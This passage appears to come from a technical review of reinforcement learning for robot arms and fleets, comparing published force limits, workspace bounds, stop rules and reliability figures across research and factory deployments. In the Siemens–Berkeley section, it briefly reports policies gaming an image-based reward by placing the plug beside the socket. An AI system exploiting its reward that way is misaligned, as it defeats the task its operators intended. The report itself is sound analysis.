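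| Task | Method | Success | Mean force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg | No penalty, soft spring | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
| Peg | IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |
| Gear | FORGE | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear | No penalty, soft spring | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N |
| Gear | IndustReal | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N |
| Nut | FORGE | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
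| Nut | IndustReal | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

FORGE used much less force than IndustReal and did at least as well on every task. But its average peaks were all above 10 newtons, the highest threshold used in its training for these tasks. The threshold influenced the policy's typical force but did not cap the peaks. A soft spring alone gave lower peaks than FORGE but failed more often. The nut has no soft-spring row because it always slipped out of the gripper without the penalty.

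The test of different controller settings has a similar limitation. Noseworthy and colleagues ran the peg policy at five stiffness settings with a force threshold of 7.5 newtons, and the force stayed consistently low. However, they compared the threshold with the mean force over each attempt, not with the peak force, which is what breaks a part.

Nguyen and colleagues gave a FORGE-style policy a threshold of 10 newtons but no force measurements. The policy sent its commands to a second learned policy, called a reflex, which adjusts the joint targets when the arm meets resistance. In a hole with 0.1 millimetres of tolerance and no position error, the combination succeeded in all 50 attempts, with a highest force of 20.7 newtons. At 0.02 millimetres, it succeeded in 29 of 50, with a highest force of 34.0 newtons. With conventional position control instead of the reflex, the policy succeeded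 in 11 of 50 attempts in that tighter hole, and the highest force was 54.4 newtons.

Across all test conditions, the highest force with the reflex ranged from 21 to 40 newtons, although the mean force never exceeded 8. The peaks are the worst from 50 attempts, estimated from motor currents, so they will be higher than FORGE's averages. Even so, they were two to four times the 10-newton threshold.

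### Tuning the threshold automatically

Some parts need more force than a cautious threshold allows, and the operator may not know how much. FORGE's policy therefore also estimates whether it has succeeded. The tuning program starts with a threshold of 7.5 newtons and raises it by 5 newtons each time an attempt runs out of time before the policy reports success.

Noseworthy and colleagues tested a policy on a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 newtons to close. Each run allowed up to three attempts, with force thresholds of 7.5, 12.5 and then 17.5 newtons. The buckle closed in all ten runs, nine times on the third attempt and once on the second, when the policy must have pushed with about 15 newtons despite the 12.5-newton threshold.

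In two of the ten runs, the buckle closed but the policy failed to recognise it. In regular use, this error would make the tuning program raise the threshold for a part that is already in place. Rah and Oh's more basic objection is that raising the limit until the insertion succeeds suits only parts that cannot break. A fragile part in a slightly misaligned socket would receive more force instead of the new approach it needed.

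The tuning tests also used an accurate target position and the same starting position every time. When Noseworthy and colleagues varied the start and set the threshold high enough from the beginning, the policy closed the buckle in 6 of 10 attempts. They attribute the failures to the buckle slipping in the gripper, and conclude that a single threshold may not suit a whole task. The arm should push gently until the buckle lines up with its socket, then push hard.

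### CG-RL: a learned force limit and an enforced gain

CG-RL, published by He and Deng in September 2026, combines a force limit that the policy learns to respect with a gain range that the controller enforces. Their results come only from simulation, where a Franka arm pushes a peg 30 millimetres into a hole tilted by 17 degrees, under force limits between 6.5 and 9 newtons.

If the policy outputs a gain of 1,550 and the permitted range is 1,400 to 1,500, the controller uses 1,500. A further step limits how quickly the gain can change. He and Deng state that the design guarantees only the gain range, and compliance with the force limit is "validated empirically rather than guaranteed formally". If the peg sticks while the setpoint moves deeper, the force grows at any gain in the range.

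CG-RL inserted the peg without exceeding the force limit in 85.8 ± 7.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 50.1 per cent for the fixed mid-range gain. The CG-RL figure is the average and standard deviation across five policies that He and Deng trained from different random seeds. CG-RL fully inserted the peg in 96.5 per cent of attempts, so about 11 per cent of attempts ended in full insertion but exceeded the limit. With the fixed gain, about 20 per cent did. Average peak forces were similar, at 6.7 newtons for CG-RL and 7.1 for the fixed gain.

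The overall success rate is a poor measure of whether the policy uses the force limit it receives. The policy kept 85.8 per cent of insertions within the limit, and a version trained without that input kept 82.4 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant. The input mattered when the limit was tight. At 6.5 newtons, the policy with the input stayed within the limit in 36.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.1 per cent for the one without it. The policy with the input inserted parts more slowly at lower limits, while the other moved in almost the same way at every limit.

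He and Deng found that letting the policy choose the gain made little difference compared with a constant request of 1,550. The policy's own requests averaged close to 1,550 whatever the permitted range, so in two of the three ranges tested, the nearest edge of the range mostly determined the gain.

CG-RL failed outside a fairly narrow set of conditions. At a limit of 5.5 newtons, most pegs still went all the way in, but no insertion stayed within the limit. The policy cannot reject a limit that is impossible to meet, so it completes the task anyway. The success rate within the limit fell to 14.9 per cent when friction rose slightly above the training range, to a coefficient of 1.25, and was 32.5 per cent when contact was a quarter stiffer than normal. It was zero when He and Deng combined high friction and stiff contact with sensor noise and a larger shift of the fixture.

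The limit applies only to force along the peg's axis, so the large sideways forces that a tilted hole produces can damage the part without counting as violations. The simulator gives the policy the exact position of the fixture and force between peg and hole. On a real arm, cameras and a wrist sensor would have to measure these, with some error.

### Comparing the three designs

The three systems enforce different quantities in the controller and leave different ones to learning.

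| | SHaRe-RL | FORGE | CG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced by the controller | Commanded force on each axis | Distance to the setpoint, and so the steady spring force | Range of the controller gain |
| Left to learning | Sideways movement and rotation | Staying below the threshold; recognising success | Staying below the force limit; speed of insertion |
| Force measurement | Sensor in the wrist | Torque sensors in the joints | Exact contact force from the simulator |
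| Possible failure | Impact before the limit shrinks; false sensor reading | Peaks above the threshold; unrecognised success during tuning | Unattainable limit; high friction; sideways force |

The methods differ most clearly if the force measurement fails and reads zero. SHaRe-RL would keep its free-space limit of 7 or 30 newtons, depending on the version. FORGE's policy might push as hard as the controller allowed, but the clipped setpoint would still limit a steady push to 20 newtons at the settings used in training. In CG-RL, the gain would stay within its range, but the force on a stuck peg could keep rising. CG-RL's simulator ended an attempt at 75 newtons, far above any of the force limits.

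Even with a working sensor, an engineer has to set the limit well below the force that breaks the part. Rah and Oh tested different limits on the plastic gears in simulation, with about 200 attempts for each limit. Their controller clamped the commanded force, but the contact force could still overshoot. When the limit was 5 newtons below each gear's breaking force, half of the gears broke, and the contact force peaked at up to 54 newtons. With a limit of 60 newtons, every gear broke. With a limit of 10 newtons, which a language model had chosen from a written description of the part, the policy seated every gear without breaking any, and the highest peak was 20 newtons.

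That margin is not always available. Suppose a clip needs 25 newtons to snap in and breaks at 30, and the force can overshoot the limit by half. The limit then has to stay below 20 newtons to protect the clip, which is too low to insert it, so no single limit works. The engineer would have to either reduce the overshoot, for example with a slower approach or a softer spring, or separate the final press from the search for alignment, as SHaRe-RL does.

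## Reinforcement learning on factory tasks

SHaRe-RL reports force limits in newtons for work with real industrial connectors. Reports of reinforcement learning closer to the production line give fewer such limits. They usually give success rates and running times, which show how well a robot did its job but not how hard it pushed or how often a safeguard stopped it.

### Connector insertion at Siemens and Berkeley

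Schoettler, Nair and colleagues at Siemens and the University of California, Berkeley, did one of the earlier studies on real industrial parts, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019). They trained a Sawyer arm to insert a USB plug, a multi-pin D-Sub plug, and a waterproof connector called Model-E that needs a firm push.

In Schoettler and colleagues' main method, a simple hand-written controller moves the plug toward the socket's expected position, and the policy adds a correction to each command. The robot starts with roughly the right movement and doesn't have to explore at random, which they expected to reduce unsafe behaviour. However, the controller does not cap the combined command, because a large correction can outweigh it.

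Each policy was tested 25 times. When the robot knew the socket's exact position, the best policies that learned from camera images inserted all three connectors every time. With a position error of 1 millimetre, they succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the USB plug, 64 per cent with the D-Sub and 76 per cent with the Model-E. The hand-written controller alone succeeded in 60, 44 and 24 per cent. A policy that succeeded in all 25 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 11 per cent.

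Only one of the three reward designs included force. It deducted 0.1 points per newton of vertical force and, in its main distance term, 1 point per centimetre from the target. Pressing with 10 newtons therefore reduced the reward as much as being a centimetre further away. Once the plug was in, the force term changed sign. This helped the policy learn, but it also rewarded pushing harder on a plug that was already in place.

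Of the other two designs, one based the reward on the difference from a goal image and the other on the electrical signal from a working connection. Neither deducted reward for force. Without the hand-written controller, some policies trained with the image reward moved the plug down in front of or behind the socket, where the image looked enough like the goal to earn reward.

Schoettler and colleagues don't state a force cap, workspace boundary or stop rule. An impedance controller ran beneath the policy 1,000 times a second, but they don't give its stiffness or the largest permitted step, so readers can't calculate the maximum steady push as they can for FORGE. They replaced the USB adapter from time to time because wear made it smoother and easier to insert.

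### 13,096 insertions at Google and DeepMind

Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They trained a Kuka iiwa arm on similar connectors from an assembly board designed by NIST, the US standards institute. The policies succeeded in 13,069 of 13,096 trials, or 99.8 per cent. Many trials used socket positions and angles that the policies had not trained on.

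Most of the 27 failures involved the USB connector, whose socket contains a loose metal part that shifts under hard contact. Luo and colleagues planned to look for gentler ways to insert the connector. They published no contact forces, so it is unclear how hard the robot pressed during successful insertions.

They did describe three kinds of limit, all without values:

- An attempt ended if the end effector left a specified workspace.
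- When the arm inserted a metal key into a lock, an attempt also ended if the measured force or torque exceeded a limit, to protect the key.
- When the arm plugged an HDMI cable into a moving socket, the policy could at first request only low speeds. The permitted range grew as the policy became more reliable.

Ending an attempt when the arm crosses the boundary gives weaker protection than clipping the setpoint to stay inside it, as HIL-SERL does with its box, because the arm has to leave the box before the attempt ends. If the program checks the position once per command, 20 times a second, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second can be 12.5 millimetres outside by then.

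In the key task with the largest starting error, the policy succeeded in 87 of 100 attempts. The other 13 may have run out of time, left the workspace or exceeded the force limit, but Luo and colleagues do not separate these outcomes. Without a count of force stops, readers cannot tell whether the policy never exceeded the force limit or did so in as many as 13 attempts, about one in eight.

The widening speed range protects the equipment while the policy is least competent. By the end of training, the policy could use the full range. It plugged in the HDMI cable in all 1,637 test attempts and took 1.09 seconds on average, almost as fast as the two people who tried it by hand. But the arm can still move at full speed if a camera fails or someone changes the scene after training.

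Luo and colleagues left safety out of their criteria for industrial use. They argue that a suitable compliant controller can provide it over the last few centimetres of an insertion, and that the shortage of compliant industrial robots is a separate obstacle. Their argument is reasonable for steady pressing, but it depends on settings they did not publish. They also say little about people's safety. In one test, a person moved the board by hand while the arm was inserting a connector, and Luo and colleagues describe no safeguard for that person.

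They also hired outside companies to solve the same tasks with conventional methods. In one of these solutions, the robot approached until it felt contact, then pressed with a preset force while searching in a spiral. This solution could tolerate only much smaller position errors than the learned policies could. But an engineer could look up and change its pressing force, whereas the learned policies' force resulted from their velocity commands, the controller and the contact.

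### AgiBot's robots at Longcheer

Jianlan Luo, the first author of both the 2021 study and HIL-SERL, later became chief scientist at AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai. AgiBot (2025) announced in November that it had used reinforcement learning on a pilot production line at Longcheer Technology, which makes phones and tablets for other brands. AgiBot said its robots could learn a new skill on the factory floor in "tens of minutes" and complete 100 per cent of tasks over extended operation. It described the conditions as "near-production".

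These claims come only from AgiBot, and The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) adds no measurements. AgiBot did not name the task or give the number of attempts, so its training time is hard to compare with HIL-SERL's 1 to 2.5 hours. A shorter time could come from a better method or an easier task.

AgiBot credits research by Luo's team as the foundation of its system, but it does not say that the robots use HIL-SERL's controller, so they may not have its force cap. The announcement contains no force cap, workspace boundary or stop rule.

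In March 2026, AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots moved to one of Longcheer's main tablet lines in Nanchang. They take tablets from a conveyor, place them in testing machines and separate out the defective ones. AgiBot (2026) reported a success rate above 99 per cent over more than 140 hours, with downtime below 4 per cent, or less than 5.6 hours for every 140. The company did not say how much of the downtime came from protective stops, jams or software faults.

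Longcheer has confirmed that the robots on this line use reinforcement learning. *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (朱, 2026), a report from the factory for China's *National Business Daily*, quotes a Longcheer executive on how the robots place a tablet. Printed codes and a camera near the gripper give the rough position. The learned policy then uses a six-axis force sensor to guide the tablet into the tester, and lifts it out and tries again if something seems wrong. The robots measure contact force, but neither company has published the force at which the robots stop or retry.

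The same executive said that training happens away from the line and that Longcheer sends the resulting policy to every robot through the cloud. This differs from the learning on the factory floor that AgiBot had described in November. A flawed policy could therefore reach all the robots at once.

From 23 to 28 June 2026, the companies livestreamed the line. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. and handled more than 17,000 tablets with a success rate of 99.99 per cent. One robot lost communication with a tester, two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to step in. *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), an article from the Shanghai government, reports that eight robots operated "24/7" and sorted good tablets from defective ones with complete accuracy. Sorting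 accuracy and handling success are different measures, so both figures can be right, but the working hours conflict.

Zhang also reports that engineers had fixed about 60 problems since the robots started on a secondary line in December, including sensor misreadings that led to robot collisions. AgiBot did not say how many collisions there were, what the robots hit, how fast they were moving or whether anyone was nearby, although workers share the line with the robots.

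The company does count comparable events in its research data. AgiBot (2026) released recordings of 14 industrial and household tasks, with 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed autonomous attempts and 10,684 segments in which a person intervened. These numbers do not measure the reliability of its factory robots, because AgiBot assembled the recordings as training material. But the recordings show that AgiBot has a way to log errors and interventions, and it could use this to report on Longcheer.

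AgiBot has since found more customers. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) describes G2 robots loading trays on the chip-testing floor of JCET in Shanghai. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) describes plans for dozens more at Lens Technology. The work resembles the Longcheer task, but that resemblance alone does not show that these robots use reinforcement learning.

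### Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6

In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve a vision-language-action model on longer tasks. Two-armed robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes in a factory. The final model succeeded in roughly 90 per cent or more of attempts on every task except folding the most varied laundry.

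The company also ran the robots for long periods. Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of espresso-making without a break and more than two hours of folding in a home that was new to the robot. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) instead reports that the espresso robot worked for 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and that the factory robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates.

The robots collected a batch of attempts, people marked each one as a success or failure, and the company retrained the model before the next batch, so the model did not learn continuously while the robots worked. For the boxes, each of two batches contained 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which a person took over at some point. The espresso task used one batch of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. The simplest laundry task used no corrections.

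The reward is −1 for every time step until the task is complete, with a large extra deduction for failure. A second model, the value function, predicts the remaining reward V, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps still to go. The training program then calculates how much better than predicted the next N steps turned out:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + Vₜ₊ₙ − Vₜ (with n = N)

During this stage of training, N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. Then A = −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. The program typically marks about the best 40 per cent of actions as good, and in operation the model receives an instruction to produce good actions.

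This calculation does not include force. A hard shove that closes a box flap sooner scores better than a gentle push, unless it damages the box and the human judge marks the attempt as a failure. An espresso attempt also fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds.

Human corrections also affect how the robot pushes. The training program marks every corrective action as good, on the assumption that experts always correct well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that experts vary in quality. If an operator frees a jammed box by pressing hard, the model learns to press hard in that situation. The corrections mainly fix large mistakes, and Amin and colleagues do not report how many prevented damage.

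Amin and colleagues disclose one setting that affects how forcefully the robot moves. After training, an operator can bias the model more strongly toward good actions. High values push its commands toward the extremes of what it has learned and can cause "overly aggressive motions", so they use moderate values. This makes such motions less likely but does not limit speed or force.

The model sends joint positions to the arms 50 times a second. If a box jams, the force depends on how the arm's own controller responds to a position it can't reach. The paper does not describe this response, and it gives no force cap, workspace boundary, stop count or damage record. Most failures in box assembly were timeouts. A robot might spend that time waiting, trying again or pressing on a stuck flap, and the success rate does not distinguish between these.

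Customers have also used the related model π0.6, which does not include this reinforcement learning step. Physical Intelligence reports that robots from the company Ultra used it to pack customer orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The figure does not show whether people stepped in because of a missed grasp or a dangerous movement.

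### What the published figures leave open

The projects differ in where the robot learned and whether its policy could change once the robot was at work. None published a numerical limit on contact force.

| Project | Where learning took place | Did the policy change in operation? | Published limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettler and colleagues, 2019 | Real arm in a laboratory | No, they tested it after training | Force penalty in one of three reward designs |
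| Luo and colleagues, 2021 | Real arms in a laboratory | No, they tested it without further training | Workspace stop, force stop for the key, widening speed range; no values |
| AgiBot pilot, 2025 | On the factory floor, according to AgiBot | Retraining for new products; otherwise not stated | None |
| Longcheer tablet line, 2026 | Away from the line | Not stated | None, although the robots measure force |
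| π∗0.6 box assembly, 2025 | Stored data, then batches of attempts in the factory | Only between batches | Time limit per attempt; none on force or space |

The robots may have had limits that were not reported. An industrial arm usually has its own protective functions, and safety standards impose duties that a press release need not mention. But without the settings, another factory cannot check whether the same limits would suit a more fragile part or a line where people work closer to the robot.

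Stop counts would show how often the safeguards intervened. Suppose two lines each handle 99.99 per cent of tablets correctly, but one arm never reaches its force limit while the other reaches it 50 times a day, backs off and succeeds on the next try. The second line depends much more on its force sensor, and a false reading from it could break a tablet or injure someone.

Damage records would also make the long runs more informative. The published success rate cannot be used to estimate the damage rate, because a tablet can pass through the tester and count as a success even if the robot has scratched its case or strained its connector. If Longcheer had inspected all 17,000 tablets and found no damage, a reader could be 95 per cent confident that the true damage rate was below about 1 in 5,700.

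## Google's robot fleets and learning without supervision

HIL-SERL keeps a person beside the arm throughout training. Before it, Google's robotics researchers had spent years training robots in groups, with one person for several machines and sometimes nobody in the room. An operator watching a single robot can stop it before it breaks something, put the objects back after each attempt, restart it after a fault and notice when a part looks worn. Without the operator, these jobs must be automated or they don't get done.

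Resetting the scene between attempts is often the hardest human job to automate. Ibarz and colleagues describe two experiments in which people did this by hand. In one they returned a hockey puck to its stick, and in the other they carried a walking robot back to its start. Both experiments ended after fewer than 1,000 attempts because the people's backs began to hurt. Some tasks, such as welding or cutting paper, can't be undone, so someone has to supply new material every time.

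### How the grasping arms choose an action

Picking objects out of a bin avoids most of this trouble. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven Kuka arms to do it, collecting 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours over four months. After a successful grasp, the arm drops the object back into the bin, which resets the scene. The system scores each attempt by photographing the bin with the arm out of view, opening the gripper over the bin and taking a second photograph. If the two differ enough, the gripper must have held something. Staff swapped the four to ten objects in each bin every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends.

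QT-Opt trains a Q-function, which takes the camera image and a possible action and estimates the total reward that will follow. It has no separate network that outputs commands, so to choose one, the program draws 64 candidate actions at random and scores them with the Q-function. It then fits a bell curve to the best six, draws another 64 from that curve and scores those too.

During this search, the program runs the geometric check described earlier, which keeps the arm in the space above the bin. The program can enforce a speed limit in the same way.

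Since the program discards unsafe candidates whatever their score, a wrong estimate cannot send the arm out of the bin. Early in training, the Q-function might give a high score to driving the gripper through the side wall, but the program would never send that command to the arm. A penalty would apply only after the arm had hit the wall. The program also has to check actions chosen for exploration, because in the later stages of data collection it chose one action in five at random.

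The limits reduced performance somewhat. The final policy succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts on unfamiliar objects, and many of its failures involved small round objects that had rolled into a corner. The workspace limits often put those objects out of reach of any policy. When the arms emptied a bin without putting anything back, success fell from 88 per cent over the first 20 grasps to 76 per cent over all 30, partly for this reason. An object stuck in a corner is likely to stay there until someone arrives, so if two of a bin's four objects get stuck overnight, the arm has half as many to practise on.

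### Why a force stop looks like a short movement

The geometric check does not cover the loose objects in the bin, so the arm relies on the wrist force sensor to stop when it hits one. The learning algorithm treats the halted movement simply as an action that ended early.

Suppose the policy commands a descent of 10 centimetres, but the fingers land on a toy after 4 centimetres and the arm stops. The training program stores the situation before the command, the command, the reward, and the situation afterwards, with the gripper 4 centimetres lower. The record does not mark the movement as a safety stop. The Q-function learns that a command to descend 10 centimetres lowers the gripper less when there is a toy underneath.

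QT-Opt calculates the value of a command as

Q = r + γV

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is 0.9 and V is the estimated value of the new situation. Each step before the end of an attempt has a reward of −0.05, to encourage quick grasps. If the gripper halts squarely over the toy and V is 0.8, the command is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67. If it halts on the edge of a box and V is 0.3, the command is worth 0.22. The policy therefore learns to avoid impacts that spoil a grasp and to use those that help. It does not learn to land gently, because soft and hard landings have the same value if they leave the gripper in the same place.

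The method suits slow tasks over a bin because halting the arm there leaves almost everything at rest, and the policy can carry on from the next camera image. A walking robot halted in mid-stride may fall over, and an arm halted while pouring keeps pouring. Moving slowly also reduces how far the arm travels before it responds. If the sensor and motors take 20 milliseconds to respond, an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second travels another 2 millimetres, compared with 2 centimetres at 1 metre per second. Neither Kalashnikov and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues give the force at which the grasping arms stopped or say how often they did.

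A stopped arm may also need someone to restart it. Kalashnikov and colleagues report that a hardware fault with no operator present could delay data collection for hours. During the delay, the model could overfit to the few new attempts, so they tied the number of training steps to the amount of new data.

In this final phase, the arms received an updated policy every 10 minutes. Over a 12-hour night, they would receive 72 versions that nobody had watched. A limit set outside the policy applies to every version, so nobody has to test each one.

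### Sorting waste in three office buildings

An office is much harder to fence off than a bin. In *Deep RL at Scale* (2023), Herzog, Rao and colleagues used a later version of QT-Opt on one-armed robots with wheeled bases. Twenty-three of them served 30 waste stations in three office buildings, moving misplaced items into the correct bin. The project lasted 24 months and produced 9,527 hours of robot experience. People who worked in the buildings and were not involved in the research filled the bins.

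In rooms that the researchers called robot classrooms, 20 robots made 540,000 attempts in four months, compared with 32,500 in the offices. The robots chose their own movements, but they depended on people to reshuffle the waste in the classrooms several times a day and to label the attempts as successes or failures, which provided the reward.

Herzog and colleagues describe three protections:

- The program confined the arm's target positions to a box around and above the waste trays, much like HIL-SERL's box, and kept the gripper from pointing upwards. It confined the wheeled base to a rectangle in front of the station.
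- The controller built a three-dimensional map of the surroundings from the robot's depth sensors. It followed a commanded path only up to the point where some part of the robot, other than the fingers, would hit something on the map.
- All motion stopped when the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object.

The 7-newton threshold is within the range that FORGE used in training, but these robots stopped when they exceeded it, whereas FORGE only reduced the reward. The peak force could still be higher than the threshold because the arm takes time to stop.

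The paper gives no rule for operating near people. It does not report how far the robots stayed from people, whether they stopped when someone approached, or whether a supervisor went with them. It also does not report how many force stops, collisions or interventions occurred.

The three protections would only partly cover a passer-by. If the depth sensors detected the person, the map could include them as an obstacle, but a fast-moving hand might no longer be where the map showed it. The wrist sensor measures contact at the gripper, so it would not register the base rolling against someone's foot or the elbow pressing on a shoulder.

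The number of visits to waste stations is uncertain. The paper's text gives 3,803, but its table of three deployment periods adds up to 343. The larger number fits the other data better, because 32,500 attempts would average about 9 per visit over 3,803 visits, but about 95 over 343. The table may cover only some of the visits.

The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53 and 52 per cent in two periods when the pandemic kept the offices quiet, and by 39 per cent once more people had returned. In the busier offices, bins overflowed, trays were tightly packed and some objects were too large to grasp. More people also came close to the robots, so records of stops would have been most useful from this period.

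The office fleet received a new policy about once a week. Before each update, the researchers used recorded data to choose the version they expected to sort best. The weekly schedule left more time to find a dangerous change than QT-Opt's 10-minute updates did, but the selection measured sorting performance, not force or collisions.

### AutoRT's written rules and human supervisors

The waste-sorting robots always had the same job. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) instead used one model to describe what each robot's camera showed and a language model to propose tasks with the objects in view. In a second pass, the language model rejected unsuitable proposals and chose whether a scripted program, a learned policy or a person steering the robot remotely would carry out each remaining task. Over seven months, 53 robots made 77,000 attempts in four buildings, with more than 20 running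 at once at the busiest times.

The language model worked under a written list of rules that began with a modified version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The researchers removed the duty to prevent harm "through inaction" because these robots could do little to prevent such harm. They also ranked a robot's duty to protect itself above its duty to obey, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage the robot.

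The more practical rules that followed barred a robot from attempting tasks involving people, animals or other living things, and from touching sharp or electrical objects. They also barred it from lifting anything heavier than a book or trying a task that needs two arms.

Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that were unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsafe or impossible tasks it let through were all meant for a person to carry out by remote control, and came from a prompt that asked for complex and creative movements. The operators refused to do them. The filter let through no unsafe or impossible autonomous tasks, but the sample was small.

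In a harder test, the researchers set up scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules or a filter, 9 of 50 proposals were safe and feasible. Adding the rules to the proposal prompt raised this to 35 of 50. When the filter also had the rules, 25 of the 30 tasks it accepted were suitable.

These rules affect which tasks a robot attempts, but not how it moves. "Pick up the sponge" breaks no rule, but the arm can hit the table while reaching for it. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that prompting alone could not guarantee safety and described additional physical safeguards. The robots stopped if the force on their joints exceeded a threshold. Unless a barrier surrounded the work area, a supervisor had to keep every active robot in sight and have a physical stop switch. Staff also removed unsafe objects during regular operation instead of relying on the language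 model to avoid them.

Force sensing in the joints can detect contact along the whole arm, including an elbow strike that a wrist sensor would miss. It is less sensitive near a joint's axis, where even a hard push produces little torque. Ahn and colleagues do not publish the threshold or the number of stops.

One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place. Supervisors also steered robots remotely to collect demonstrations, and Ahn and colleagues gave this work priority even if the autonomous robots then received help less often. A supervisor guiding one robot through a delicate task may not notice what four other robots are doing.

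AutoRT provides little evidence about the safety of learned policies. Scripted programs made about 73,300 of the attempts, people made 3,060, and RT-2, a learned policy, made only 936, or 1.2 per cent. RT-2 succeeded in 4.7 per cent of its attempts, and the researchers used it sparingly because it failed so often in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Larger fleets in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have tried to judge success automatically in tasks where comparing two photographs is not enough. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps remain in a task. The training program derives both a reward and a test for success from this prediction, so a fleet can practise with little supervision. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) treats a reliable check of success as a condition for this kind of learning.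 Such a check does not cover damage the robot causes while completing the task, such as a dent in the table.

According to *ManiAgent* (2025), automated data collection often still needs substantial human oversight to reset scenes and recover from failures. A robot can instead learn both to perform a task and to undo it, as a system called MEDAL++ does. Undoing the task resets the scene, but the robot then has two movements that can go wrong, and it cannot undo a breakage.

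Several of the newest fleets rely on people to correct the robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), from a group that includes AgiBot, describes 16 two-armed robots that learned eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The robots shared their recordings of autonomous attempts and human interventions, and a single policy reached an average success rate of 95 per cent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends shared learning to 96 robots. In their use of people, fleets that depend on corrections are closer to HIL-SERL than to the grasping arms that Google left running overnight in 2018.

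Adding robots shortens the training time but can increase the total time that robots spend moving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that with a fleet-training system called SOP, one robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80 per cent success, and four took 72. The four robots therefore ran for a total of 288 robot-minutes, about two thirds more than the single robot. If each robot-minute carries the same risk of a collision, the larger fleet would have more collisions on average before reaching the same skill.

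The survey also describes Sirius-Fleet, which predicts whether a robot's next actions are likely to fail and calls a person if they are. This lets one person supervise more robots. But the person has to arrive in time, and a robot can press too hard even during a movement that is likely to succeed.

### Worn fingers and dark images

A fleet can stay within all its force limits while its performance declines. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on the gripper fingers reduced the success of an earlier grasping policy by 5 per cent in as few as 800 grasps on one robot. The QT-Opt arms averaged about 725 attempts per robot-hour, so 800 grasps at that pace would take just over an hour.

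A force stop compares the present reading with a threshold, so it does not detect worn fingers, which let objects slip without producing dangerous force and may even lower the reading. The fault shows up only in the success rate over many attempts, where it is still hard to see. Kalashnikov and colleagues measured the earlier policy's success rate at 78 per cent. If it fell to 73, an engineer would need to compare roughly 600 grasps from before the change with 600 from after it to distinguish the drop from chance, and the fingers would wear further in the meantime.

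Wear can also distort research results. If a laboratory tests one policy on Monday and another on Thursday, the second may look worse only because the robot's fingers are more worn. Ibarz and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons between policies. One way is to alternate the two on the same robot so that wear affects both about equally.

In one case, the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, and the very dark camera images spoiled some of the data. A force sensor could not have detected this problem because it involved no contact. Darkness could also corrupt a reward that depends on comparing two photographs of the bin. If both are almost black, they barely differ, and the program may record a successful grasp as a failure.

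A simple brightness check could have caught the dark images, but only if someone had thought to add one. Ibarz and colleagues advise looking at samples of the data and training on it early, before months of it accumulate. They also see a benefit in running robots around the clock, because a policy trained in varied light handles lighting changes better.

Drift can also affect the protective sensors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists sensor drift among the practical problems of robots that learn from their own experience, along with rare but severe failures and irreversible actions. If a force sensor has drifted by 2 newtons, a stop set at 7 newtons might trigger at 9 in one direction, letting the robot press harder than intended, and at 5 in the other, stopping it unnecessarily.

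### One actuator, twelve hours and six safeguards

In *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023), Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues at Virginia Tech trained a policy to control a single series elastic actuator, a motor that acts through a spring. The actuator swung a 30-centimetre pendulum with a 22.6-kilogram weight at the end. The policy set the motor current 100 times a second and learned to produce a force that rose and fell by 50 newtons. Training took 21 hours, 12 of them overnight with no operator present. The average force error was 25 newtons lower after 21 hours than after 18 minutes.

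Six safeguards protected the equipment.

| Safeguard | Limit or action | Intended to catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning boundary | Beyond ±0.25 radians, a constant current pushes the pendulum back | Wide swings, without ending the training | A false position reading |
| Emergency stop limits | Motor commands end beyond ±0.35 radians or ±1,700 newtons | Swings and forces that the learning boundary did not contain | A false position reading, unless the force is also too high |
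| Current monitor | Power supply limited to ±1.5 amperes | Excessive motor commands | Harmful vibration at lower currents |
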